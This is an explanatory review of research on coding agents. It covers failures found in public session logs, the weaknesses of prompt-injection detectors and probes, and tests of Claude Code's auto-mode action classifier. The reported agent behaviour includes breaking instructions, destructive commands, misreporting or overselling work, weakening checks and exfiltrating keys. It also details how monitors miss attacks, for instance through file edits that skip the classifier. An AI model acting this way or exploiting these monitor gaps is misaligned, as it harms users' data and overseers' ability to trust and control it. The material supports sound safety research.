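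Semgrep's findings are not confirmed vulnerabilities, and a third of them came from one rule about build scripts that refer to outside components by a changeable label. Developers who leave all the coding to an agent may also work on different projects or check the results less carefully, so the comparison does not prove that agents caused the difference. The flaws could expose the finished software to attack, but they are not evidence of an attack on the agent.

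### How the 20,574-session study worked

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined 14,789 SpecStory sessions with 5,785 from the first release of SWE-chat. The agent worked inside a code editor, such as Cursor, in about 12,200 sessions and ran from the command line, as Claude Code usually does, in the other 8,300 or so.

The researchers looked for episodes in which an agent did something other than what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer visibly objected. In one episode, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the format, and the developer replied that the whole presentation should be landscape.

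OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may make sense only in light of an instruction in the third. For each episode, it wrote a short description and copied the supporting messages. This produced 29,896 records, many of them wrong. Tang and colleagues read 100 of the records and found two kinds of false alarm.

Sometimes the model applied its own standards, for example by flagging agents for starting work without asking first, although the developer had shown no sign of minding. In other cases, it flagged agents for things the log could not establish. It might conclude that an agent had never edited a file because the edit was missing from the conversation, but many coding tools keep edits outside the chat log.

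The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 check in a second pass whether each record's quotations supported its description. It kept 16,118 records (53.9%). Of the 13,778 it rejected, 42% applied the model's own standards and 58% depended on something missing from the log. The instructions for this pass defined the common errors. In a test without those definitions, the model kept 74% of records instead of 56%. People checked 30 of the extra records and found that 27 were false alarms.

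Two experts then reviewed 200 of the surviving records. Every quotation was genuine, and 93% of the records described a real episode (95% confidence interval 89% to 96%). Annotators also read 30 sessions to look for missed episodes and rated coverage at 1.77 out of 2 on average. This is a good score, but it doesn't account for problems that drew no visible objection.

Some of the rejected records would interest someone looking for attacks. About 2,060 of them flagged an agent for doing something nobody had requested, and the second pass rejected them mainly because the developer had not objected. That makes sense in a study of developers' complaints, but a developer who didn't notice an unauthorised upload wouldn't object to it either.

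### What the agents did wrong

The table gives each problem's share of the 16,118 episodes. The columns add up to more than 100% because about 30% of episodes have more than one label.

| What the agent did | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
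| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed a technical problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Violations of instructions range from trivial to serious. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, while others ran destructive commands without permission. One agent replaced the system's store of user accounts while helping to set up passwordless login. The developer said this had destroyed users' data, and the agent's next changes would have deleted the accounts again.

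The category of going beyond the request is the closest match to an overeager action. It includes the slide episode and cases where an agent added infrastructure nobody had asked for. Destructive commands can count as broken instructions instead, so the 10.20% figure does not include every case of an agent overstepping its authority.

Misreported work is a problem for investigators as well as developers. One agent announced that all ten parts of a task were complete and working, but the developer's next message contained a database error from the new feature. Claude similarly exaggerated its results to the espionage group.

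When command-line agents caused damage, it affected outside systems in 7.8% of episodes, compared with 1.6% for agents in editors. One likely reason is that developers more often let command-line agents publish software and use outside services. But command-line and editor users also used different agents for different tasks, so the setting alone may not explain the gap. Within SpecStory sessions alone, broken instructions were still more common on the command line (44.75%) than in editors (32.26%).

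Editor sessions had about 0.13 episodes per developer message, compared with 0.05 on the command line. This does not show that command-line agents behave better, because developers who hand over larger jobs may see less of what the agent does. *RealSWE* (2026), which examined prompts from SWE-chat, also found that the user had not necessarily written the text recorded as a user's message. If the filters missed such text, the message count would be too high and the rate per message too low.

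### How serious the damage was

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only time or trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to undo, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to undo. Five of those 11 affected outside systems. In the serious cases, for example, agents finalised a release without confirmation, or rewrote a project's history and deleted the developer's uncommitted work.

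Severity was the least reliable label. GPT-5.4 gave the same rating as the experts in only 64 of 100 sampled episodes, and the two experts had initially agreed with each other in 71. When Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the analysis on 500 sessions, the two models often disagreed about whether an episode had caused easily reversible damage or none. Both put fewer than 2% of episodes in the most serious categories, but 2% of the full set would be about 320 episodes, far more than 11. Severe damage seems rare among these episodes, but its exact frequency is uncertain.

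The labels for why an episode happened were also weak, with 72% accuracy, compared with 84% for the labels for what the agent did wrong.

Tang and colleagues report that in 91.49% of episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. They conclude that safety depends heavily on developers' supervision. That may be true, but the method makes a high figure likely, because it usually doesn't count mistakes that an agent corrects before the developer complains.

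### What changed over time

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell. Violated instructions and misreported work grew as a share of episodes, while faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach shrank.

A problem can make up a growing share of episodes while becoming less common. Suppose that every 100 messages led to 12 episodes at first, four of them broken instructions, and later to six, three of them broken instructions. The share of broken instructions would rise from a third to a half, while their rate fell from four to three per 100 messages.

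The share of broken instructions grew by a statistically significant amount for both editor and command-line agents. The growth in the share of misreported work was significant only when the researchers combined the two groups, so some of it may come from the larger number of command-line sessions in later months. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than honest reports or obedience to instructions, but they cannot test this with their data.

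### Problems that a developer never notices

In the invented session, the agent sends the shop's payment key to an outside address, completes the upgrade and reports success. A developer with a working upgrade has no reason to object, so the study would record no episode. If the first pass did record the upload, the second pass would probably reject it. The log would not include a complaint made to the payment company two days later.

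The planted sentence might not reach the model that reads the log, because the researchers saved space by keeping only the beginning and end of long agent turns. In very long sessions they kept 500 characters per turn, so a sentence in the middle of a fetched web page would probably be cut.

A developer may also be pleased with an overeager action. If an agent gets past a failed login by using a colleague's key, the developer may keep working, and the colleague is not there to object.

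A judge that compares the agent's words with its actions can find some of these cases. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) used such a judge on 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and the research group's own work. It reports severe overselling, in which an agent made its work sound more successful or better tested than it was, in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. It also reports severe cases of an agent weakening or avoiding checks on its work without permission in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. In one session, an agent asked 16 questions through a broken tool that returned no answers, then made up the developer's choices and saved them as decisions.

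These rates are much higher than one would expect from the 11 episodes of lasting damage, mainly because Transluce counts blatant misconduct as severe even if it causes little damage. One user's sessions supplied almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, perhaps because that user's review rules were unusually detailed and so gave agents more ways to break them. The judge did not look for prompt injections or stolen data.

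### Who publishes their logs

Most SpecStory projects in *Programming by Chat* were small and new. Two-thirds had a single contributor, and the median project had 15 commits over four active days. Such a project is unlikely to hold customer records or a colleague's credentials, so an agent can do less harm there than inside a bank. The published logs therefore probably understate how serious the damage can be elsewhere. They are less useful for estimating how often agents overstep in companies, where developers may set more rules but also restrict what agents can do.

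A few projects supply a large share of the sessions in SWE-chat. About 16% come from Entire's own code repository. Lim and Neo (2026) selected a subset of SWE-chat to build the tests in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They found that a random draw of 100 sessions from this subset would include about 30 from one project, so they balanced their sample across projects.

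SWE-chat's figures have also changed as it has grown. Between April and September 2026, the number of repositories rose from 205 to 707, and the share of agent-written code that developers kept rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Better models and new contributors could each account for part of the increase. The 20,574-session study used the April release, so its results might differ with the newer data.

Some of the worst sessions are probably missing. Entire does not publish a session if the developer abandons all of the agent's work. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if this happened in 20% of all sessions, and each scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73 to 59 out of 100. A developer who discovers a theft also has reason to delete the log, because it may contain the stolen key.

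### Searching public logs for attacks

No published study appears to have searched either collection for prompt injections. SWE-chat would be the better place to start because it includes tool results. An investigator could look for cases where an outside address first appears in a web page or file and the agent later sends data to it. Someone would still have to read the matches, because installation guides often include legitimate instructions to contact an outside address.

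Finding no attacks in SWE-chat would prove little about injections on the web, because only 6,979 of its 2 million tool calls are web searches or page fetches. If each had opened one random page, the expected number of pages with a planted instruction would be about 0.06, based on the rate from the October 2025 web scan. Bug reports and software packages may be riskier, but nobody has published a comparable rate for them.

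The lack of a search also matters for research on detectors. Baumann and colleagues mention a benchmark for agent monitors, SLEIGHT-Bench, that uses SWE-chat sessions as examples of harmless work. Nearly all of them probably are harmless, but if a monitor found a real attack in one, the benchmark could count it as a false alarm.

Nobody has published a count of leaked credentials in the two collections either. Before releasing SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues removed credentials with a scanner called TruffleHog, but they did not report how many they found. Scanners can miss some, and *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which uses SWE-chat sessions, warns that recorded sessions can contain private code and credentials. Cleaning the research copy also does not change the original logs, which thieves can search on GitHub as easily as researchers can. SpecStory (2026) notes that keys can get into logs through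 pasted messages, command output and error messages, and offers a tool that blocks a commit if the logs in it seem to contain secrets.

*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) reports such a count from a search of a different set of logs, covering 230,935 sessions with a cybersecurity agent. Users had often pasted in settings that contained live keys, and 1,758 sessions (0.76%) included details such as the names of internal servers.

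The nearest figure for ordinary programming comes from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets. The company found secrets in 3.2% of public commits made with Claude Code's help, compared with 1.5% of all public commits on GitHub. The figures cover published code, not session logs, and do not show whether an attacker was involved.

Researchers could also survey the developers, asking whether they had later discovered a stolen key or an unexplained charge, and then check the logs from the days before. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), another study of SpecStory logs, found public email addresses for 652 developers and delivered 589 invitations to a survey about how they use AI tools.

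## Prompt-injection detectors trained on made-up attacks

To search the public coding logs for prompt injections, researchers would need a detector that can tell planted instructions from the ordinary ones in web pages, manuals and bug reports. Developers have few confirmed attacks from real sessions, so they train detectors mostly on attacks that researchers, contestants or language models made up. These detectors do almost perfectly on tests drawn from the same material, but on unfamiliar material they often miss far more attacks, flag a lot of harmless text, or both.

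### Training a text classifier or a probe

Developers train a text classifier on thousands of passages labelled as attacks or harmless. The simplest classifiers count words and pairs of words and give each a weight. For others, developers take a small language model, such as DeBERTa or DistilBERT, and adjust it until its outputs match the labels. The classifier then gives each new passage a score between 0 and 1, and the operator flags everything above a chosen threshold.

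An activation probe uses the internal workings of a language model instead of the text. As the model processes a passage, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). For a linear probe, the developer chooses one layer, takes the activations *h* at the last token, and finds weights *w* and a constant *b* for which

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

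is close to 1 for attacks and close to 0 for harmless text. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

A probe adds almost no computation while an agent is running, because the agent's model computes the activations anyway. Anthropic runs injection probes on tool results in many of its products, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. But logs normally contain only text, so to use a probe on old sessions, an operator must either have saved its scores at the time or run a model over the logs again.

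### Why a random split is too easy

Developers usually test a detector by setting aside a random part of their examples and training on the rest. Suppose all their harmless examples are office emails and all their attacks come from a hacking game. A detector could get every answer right just by recognising emails, and the test would not reveal this because its examples come from the same two sources.

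*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect on about 105,000 texts from 18 public datasets. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only attacks, five only harmless text, and six both. Fomin compared the usual random split with a stricter test that trains a probe on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

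The measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model that supplies the activations | Random split | Left-out dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

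At an AUROC of 0.912, the Llama probe ranks 8.8% of pairs wrongly instead of 0.4%, which is 22 times as many.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets and between probes. On one dataset the Llama probe's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, and on another only from 97.9% to 96.7%. When Fomin left InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool results, out of the training data, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of its attacks and the smallest Qwen probe caught none. Operators therefore can't tell from an average how well a probe will work on their own logs.

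A separate classifier could name the dataset a text came from 96.6% of the time, so detectors could easily use the source as a shortcut. It is less clear how much they rely on it. Fomin found 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, but removing them barely changed the AUROC. The gap was also large on datasets that mix attacks with harmless text, so datasets that contain only one or the other don't fully explain it. Fomin tried seven standard ways to make a classifier work better on new data, and the best improved accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

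### Thresholds that fail on new data

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks texts, so an operator still has to choose a threshold. A common method is to fix the false-positive rate in advance. To allow a rate of 1%, for example, the operator scores 10,000 harmless texts, sets the threshold so that 100 of them score above it, and keeps that threshold for new data.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three published detectors: ProtectAI's injection classifier and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to allow 1% false alarms on ordinary prompts, then applied the same threshold to other public datasets.

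| | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Injections typed as prompts | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training) | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Scams and misinformation planted in documents | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Planted instructions that change the model's task, such as "translate this" | 69% | 69% | 97% |
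| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary emails and tables | 40% | 15% | 3% |
| Harmless prompts with suspicious words | 46% | 19% | 13% |

The detectors did well on jailbreaks, which resemble their training data, but badly on instructions inside documents, the form an injection usually takes in an agent's log. ProtectAI's threshold also produced 40 times as many false alarms on emails and tables as Biswas had allowed. Biswas set the thresholds with only 399 harmless prompts, so each threshold depended on about four of them.

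People often read a score of 0.02 as a 2% chance of an attack. This is correct if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the items with that score are attacks. On the documents with scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard had an average calibration error of 0.062. For the attacks alone, the error was 0.907, which means their average score was about 0.09 when it should have been 1. Only 60 of the 838 documents were attacks, so this error added only about 0.065 to the average. Attacks are much rarer in real logs, so an overall calibration figure would hardly reflect the errors on them.

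Biswas also reports that the missed attacks scored very close to zero. This is partly because the thresholds were only 0.004 to 0.028, and an attack has to score below the threshold to be missed. The low average score across all the attacks is better evidence, and it suggests that reviewers who check only borderline scores would overlook many attacks.

Changing a detector's threshold helps only if the detector still ranks attacks above harmless text. Biswas tested an open language model as a judge, and the model missed 80.5% of the planted instructions that change a model's task at its fixed threshold. Its AUROC on these attacks was 0.909, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. ProtectAI's detector had an AUROC of 0.424 on the same attacks, which is worse than guessing, and changing its threshold would not correct the ranking.

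The wording of a judge's prompt also affects how many attacks it catches. In Fomin's tests, the same model caught 11% of planted instructions with one prompt and 93% with another. The second prompt also flagged 18.9% of the harmless texts.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) found that no detector was best in every test. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless prompts, a DeBERTa classifier caught 74% of attacks from familiar datasets but only 10% in a large set of injections it had not trained on. On another unfamiliar set, full of harmless prompts with suspicious words, a simple word-counting classifier had the best overall score, although DeBERTa caught more attacks at the 1% limit. The classifiers were trained on only 694 prompts. The familiar test had just 40 harmless prompts, so the 1% limit in effect allowed no false alarms. Akinrele and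 Gowda also used the test results to set the detection threshold for the 1% limit, which overstates the detectors' performance.

### Harmless text about security

Like the phrase searches in the two web scans, detectors can mistake a text about prompt injection for an attack. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested how often detectors confuse the two, using three detectors that Shire and Kim trained and four published ones they left unchanged. Of the published four, ProtectAI and DeBERTa-PI are injection detectors, and Shire and Kim treat Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 as more general safety filters.

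The benchmark has an ordinary test set of 3,918 texts, about half of them attacks, and several harder sets. One contains 1,472 harmless texts about subjects such as security and system prompts. Shire and Kim took 872 of these from public collections of chats and instructions, and added 600 texts designed to be difficult. Two people independently checked a sample of 200 and agreed in 199 cases on whether the text was harmless. Another set has 405 disguised attacks, which replace letters with digits or similar-looking characters, or contain invisible characters.

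The usual overall score is F1, which combines precision *p* and recall *r* as 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*). A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | F1 on the ordinary test | False alarms, public security texts | False alarms, specially written texts | Disguised attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.966 | 46% | 33% | 97% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46% | 48% | 99% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31% | 48% | 99% |
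| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 8% | 41% | 91% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82% | 77% | 97% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10% | 22% | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.569 | 24% | 10% | 48% |

DeBERTa has the best F1 and flags only 1.24% of ordinary harmless texts, but nearly a third of the public texts about security. The general filters raise fewer false alarms on the security texts than most of the injection detectors do, but they catch fewer than half of the attacks in the ordinary test. The first three detectors' results on disguised attacks are less impressive than they look, because those detectors were trained on the same types of disguise.

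Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. DeBERTa scored about a third of the harmless security texts above 0.9, so a threshold high enough to exclude them would also miss many attacks. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for the three detectors they trained. No threshold gave any detector an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 10% or lower on the public security texts. DeBERTa's lowest false-alarm rate at that F1 was about 23%.

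Some results are especially worrying for agent logs. In the word-counting detector, "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system" were among the security-related words that counted most towards labelling a text an attack, and "tool" and "system" appear often in the logs of coding agents. When Shire and Kim put harmless security texts into JSON, a format that many tools use for their results, DeBERTa flagged 72% of them as attacks. DistilBERT caught only 44% of attacks phrased in programming vocabulary.

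### Probes that recognise the point in a conversation

A probe can also learn when attacks tend to occur instead of what they contain. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* tested this on six open models with AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking and office tasks. The probes had to recognise the moment just after an agent read planted text.

The standard test compares those moments with other moments from the same attacked sessions. But in AgentDojo, injections appear at predictable steps and usually make the tool result longer. The researchers built a baseline from seven numbers, such as the step number and the length of the latest tool result, without using the text or the model's activations. In applications it had trained on, this baseline reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and the probes scored only slightly higher.

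The researchers then changed what the agent read but kept everything before it the same. In one task, an agent opens a bill that contains a formatted message with instructions to send money to an attacker. The table shows how often probes flagged each altered version across all tasks, at a threshold of 0.5. The figures are medians for the six models in familiar applications.

| What the agent reads | Should the probe flag it? | Standard probe | Retrained probe |
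|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's request without its special formatting | Yes | 98% | 96% |
| The original document with no injection | No | 80% | 17% |
| A harmless notice in the attack's formatting | No | 98% | 11% |
| A harmless instruction to a person, such as to bring a laptop | No | 90% | 33% |

The standard probes still picked up part of the injection. Comparing each attack with the same moment in a clean session gave a median AUROC of 0.87, which is well above chance but much lower than the 0.99 in the standard test.

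To retrain the probes, the researchers added clean sessions, harmless notices in the attack's formatting, and attacks without formatting to the training data. They also changed how they fitted the linear classifier. To separate the effects of the two changes, they fitted a classifier to the old data with the new method, and it still flagged 59% of the clean documents and 95% of the harmless notices. They concluded that the change in training data caused the fall in false alarms.

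The new classifier caught more attacks than the standard probe. With a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms on the training applications, the standard probe caught 79% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. The new classifier caught 91% with the old data and 95% with the new data.

Retraining helped less in applications the probes had not been trained on. False alarms stayed low, but the retrained probe flagged only 58% of unformatted attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe. The results also depended heavily on the threshold. When the researchers set it using harmless tool results from the new application, the standard probe caught 87% of successful attacks and the retrained one 74%. At such a strict threshold, the standard probe's false alarms on clean documents mattered much less.

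The new data also improved a simple word-counting detector, reducing the share of harmless notices it flagged from 81% to 4%. For the typical model, it caught every attack that had fooled the agent in familiar applications. In new applications, it caught only 38% with its old threshold, while the retrained probe caught 82%.

Extra training data seems to work best on texts that closely resemble it. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless security texts in the style of their specially written test to their training data. DeBERTa's false alarm rate on that test fell from 48% to 0.1%, but its rate on the public security texts only fell from 31.4% to 31.0%. The retrained probes similarly flagged 49% of harmless notices when the researchers used other attack formats. Harmless examples from an operator's own logs might therefore help more than invented ones, but neither study tested this.

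### Longer inputs in Gemini

These results come from benchmarks, apart from some real chats among the harmless texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real use. Its probes are meant to detect users who want help with cyberattacks, rather than planted text, but the same practical problems arise in agent logs. The harmless data included real user traffic with personal details removed. Google used the findings when it added misuse probes to Gemini, but the error rates come from test sets rather than from the probes in use.

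Probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones, partly because a simple probe averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose each of 20 harmful tokens scores 5 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 40 tokens, the average is (20 × 5 − 20) / 40 = 2, which suggests an attack. An agent's session can easily reach 10,000 tokens. At that length, the same 20 harmful tokens give an average of (20 × 5 − 9,980) / 10,000, or about −1, and the probe misses them.

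Kramár and colleagues designed a probe called MultiMax to avoid training on long prompts, which would have required more than ten times the resources. MultiMax uses the highest-scoring tokens rather than the average, so harmless text around an attack cannot dilute its score. It did better on long prompts than earlier designs. The researchers also needed varied training data, and they did not fully solve the problems posed by multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. Their methods made little difference against attackers who kept adjusting their prompts to get past the probe.

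They also combined a probe, which classifies the clear cases, with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classifies the uncertain ones. One version made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, when false alarms were weighted most heavily. Another sent 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. If the probe behaves like the detectors Biswas tested, it will score some attacks close to zero and never pass them to Flash.

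### False alarms in a million tool results

Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector flagged 1.24% of ordinary harmless texts. At that rate, a million harmless tool results would produce

1,000,000 × 0.0124 = 12,400 false alarms.

The test's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.70% to 1.62%, or 7,000 to 16,200 false alarms. As in the earlier example, 100 real attacks would make up less than 1% of the alarms. A language model taking one second per alarm could check them all in about three and a half hours, but people could not read that many every day.

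The number of false alarms depends heavily on what the tools return. If 5% of the results were about security and the detector flagged 31.4% of those, the total would rise to about 27,500, and more than half would come from that 5%.

The 1.24% rate was also measured on paraphrased chat prompts, not tool results. The retrained AgentDojo probes give a rough comparison because they read simulated tool results. With thresholds meant to flag 1% of normal results, they flagged 1% to 7% in new applications, depending on the model. That would mean 10,000 to 70,000 false alarms per million normal results.

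When injections are rare, an operator can easily estimate a detector's false-positive rate from the share of logged tool results it flags, without reading any of the alarms. If only one tool result in 10,000 contains an injection, the two figures will be within about 0.01 percentage points of each other.

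## Claude Code's action classifier on real and synthetic cases

An operator can also screen what an agent does instead of what it reads. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the developer. It checks actions before they run rather than searching old logs, but Anthropic tested it on both real actions from past sessions and synthetic ones. Few companies have published results for the same detector on both. The classifier missed a larger share of the real cases than of the synthetic ones, but the two sets contained different kinds of action, so this doesn't prove that synthetic cases are easier.

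### Which actions the classifier checks

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the developer to approve most commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, developers approved 93% of these requests and tended to stop reading them closely. In one incident from Anthropic's log, an agent deleted branches of a shared project because it misread an instruction. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster.

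In auto mode, Claude Code treats actions in three ways:

- It runs actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, without a check. The same applies to specific commands that the user has approved in advance.
- It lets the agent edit files in the project folder, because developers can review those edits later and undo them.
- It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

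In the invented session, the agent could therefore open the shop's settings file without a check, even if the shop's rules forbade it. The classifier would check the command that sends the file to an outside address.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes the tool results because attackers can plant text in them. The classifier would never read the forum page with the planted sentence, but it could still detect that the developer had not asked the agent to send secrets anywhere. The drawback is that if an agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

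Anthropic tried two other versions of the classifier. One also read explanations and tool results, and it did worse on overeager actions. The other read only tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The classifier, which originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. Actions that pass this stage run immediately. If the first stage would block an action, the same model reads the same input again and reasons step by step before it decides. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives a notice and usually tries something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

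### Results on three test sets

| Test set | Source | Error | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls | Real sessions of Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 overeager actions | Real sessions where an employee refused the action or it drew a flag later | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 exfiltration attempts | Generated for the test | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

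The first stage flagged about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary tool calls, and the second released all but 40. The second stage also released about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the exfiltration attempts that the first had correctly flagged. These errors account for most of the misses in both sets.

The first section's example of two-stage screening assumed a judge that kept 90% of true alarms and 1% of false ones. Anthropic's second stage kept about 89% of true alarms for overeager actions, but 4.7% of false ones. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, a million actions would lead to about 83 correct blocks and 4,000 wrong ones. A wrong block does little harm in auto mode because the agent can usually find another way, but someone searching old logs might have to read all 4,000 false alarms.

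In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, if a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed set of code changes, the classifier may wrongly treat the request as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

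The product has changed since then. In documentation from November 2026, Anthropic says a user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite. The default classifier is now Claude Sonnet 5, so the error rates in the table may no longer apply.

### Comparing the real and synthetic results

If the classifier missed nine of the 52 real actions, or about 17%, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is about 9% to 30%. For the synthetic attempts, 57 misses in 1,000 give an interval of 4.4% to 7.3%. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the two rates, but the true gap could be much smaller or larger than the published one. The first-stage rate of 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, perhaps because Anthropic averaged several runs.

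The interval accounts only for chance, and the 52 actions are not a random sample. The sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect. Anthropic also used its set of real overeager actions to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read. Both problems probably make the 17% figure too low.

The kind of action matters as well.

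| | Real cases | Synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 17% missed | No test |
| Data exfiltration | No test | 5.7% missed |

Sending a file of passwords to an unknown address is suspicious in almost any session, but whether deleting a branch is harmful depends on whether the user asked for that branch to be deleted. Real exfiltration might therefore be easier to detect than real overeager actions. But many of the synthetic exfiltration attempts disguised what they were doing, which should have made them harder to catch. To separate the effect of synthetic data from the effect of the action, Anthropic would have to test the classifier on real exfiltration attempts or synthetic overeager actions.

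### An independent test with ambiguous requests

Outside researchers have built a close equivalent of the missing synthetic test of overeager actions, and the classifier did much worse on it than on real overeager actions. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting stored files. They varied how precise each request was, how many items it covered and whether it affected a live system. For each request, they decided in advance which items the agent could change and placed forbidden items with similar names beside them.

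The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus, another of Anthropic's models, judged whether each action stayed within the limits. A person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44.

| | Actions | Forbidden actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Checked by the classifier | 160 | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
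| File edits that skipped the classifier | 93 | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The file edits explain part of the high miss rate. When an agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the list of files instead. The test kept this list in the project folder, where Claude Code allows edits without a check. Many companies keep such records on a separate server, but some manage live systems through files in a project folder. The November documentation still exempts most edits in the project folder.

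Even among the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70.3%. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their results directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately tested the limits of what a user had authorised, while Anthropic used accidents from ordinary work.

Their requests may also have left out information that the classifier needed. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents. The three agents submitted 143 forbidden actions for approval, and 132 of these broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. For example, one request asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose, but the answer key permitted deleting only the user's own. A careful person with the same information might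 have approved the action too. Ji and colleagues say their answer key applies each request mechanically, so the two groups disagree about how clear the requests were.

The newer Claude Code blocked 11 of 24 forbidden actions (46%) and 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. It missed the other 13 forbidden actions (54%), but when Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 twice more, it missed 10 and then 16. Anthropic's result on 52 actions might also vary by several cases from run to run.

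Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which items the agent could change. Claude Code missed two of the 24 actions, down from 16, and blocked 2% of permitted actions, down from 42%. They took these rules from the answer key, so the results apply to complete and correct rules, which real users may not provide.

Clear limits also change what agents attempt. When the three agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed a forbidden action. When Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, removed a statement of what the user had authorised from otherwise identical tasks, Claude Code's rate of overeager actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. This figure is unrelated to the classifier's 17% miss rate. A synthetic test that states the limits can therefore make agents look safer than they are with users who don't state them.

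Retrospective screening can use the tool results that Claude Code's classifier leaves out. In a separate test of nine models, Yang and colleagues found that tool results helped only when the request stated the rules. Adding them then reduced misses from 9% to 2%. When the rules were missing, misses were 58% without tool results and 62% with them. To get a similar benefit from old logs, an operator would need a record of what the agent was allowed to do. Reading tool results would also expose the judge to any instructions planted in them.

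### Synthetic attacks in real sessions

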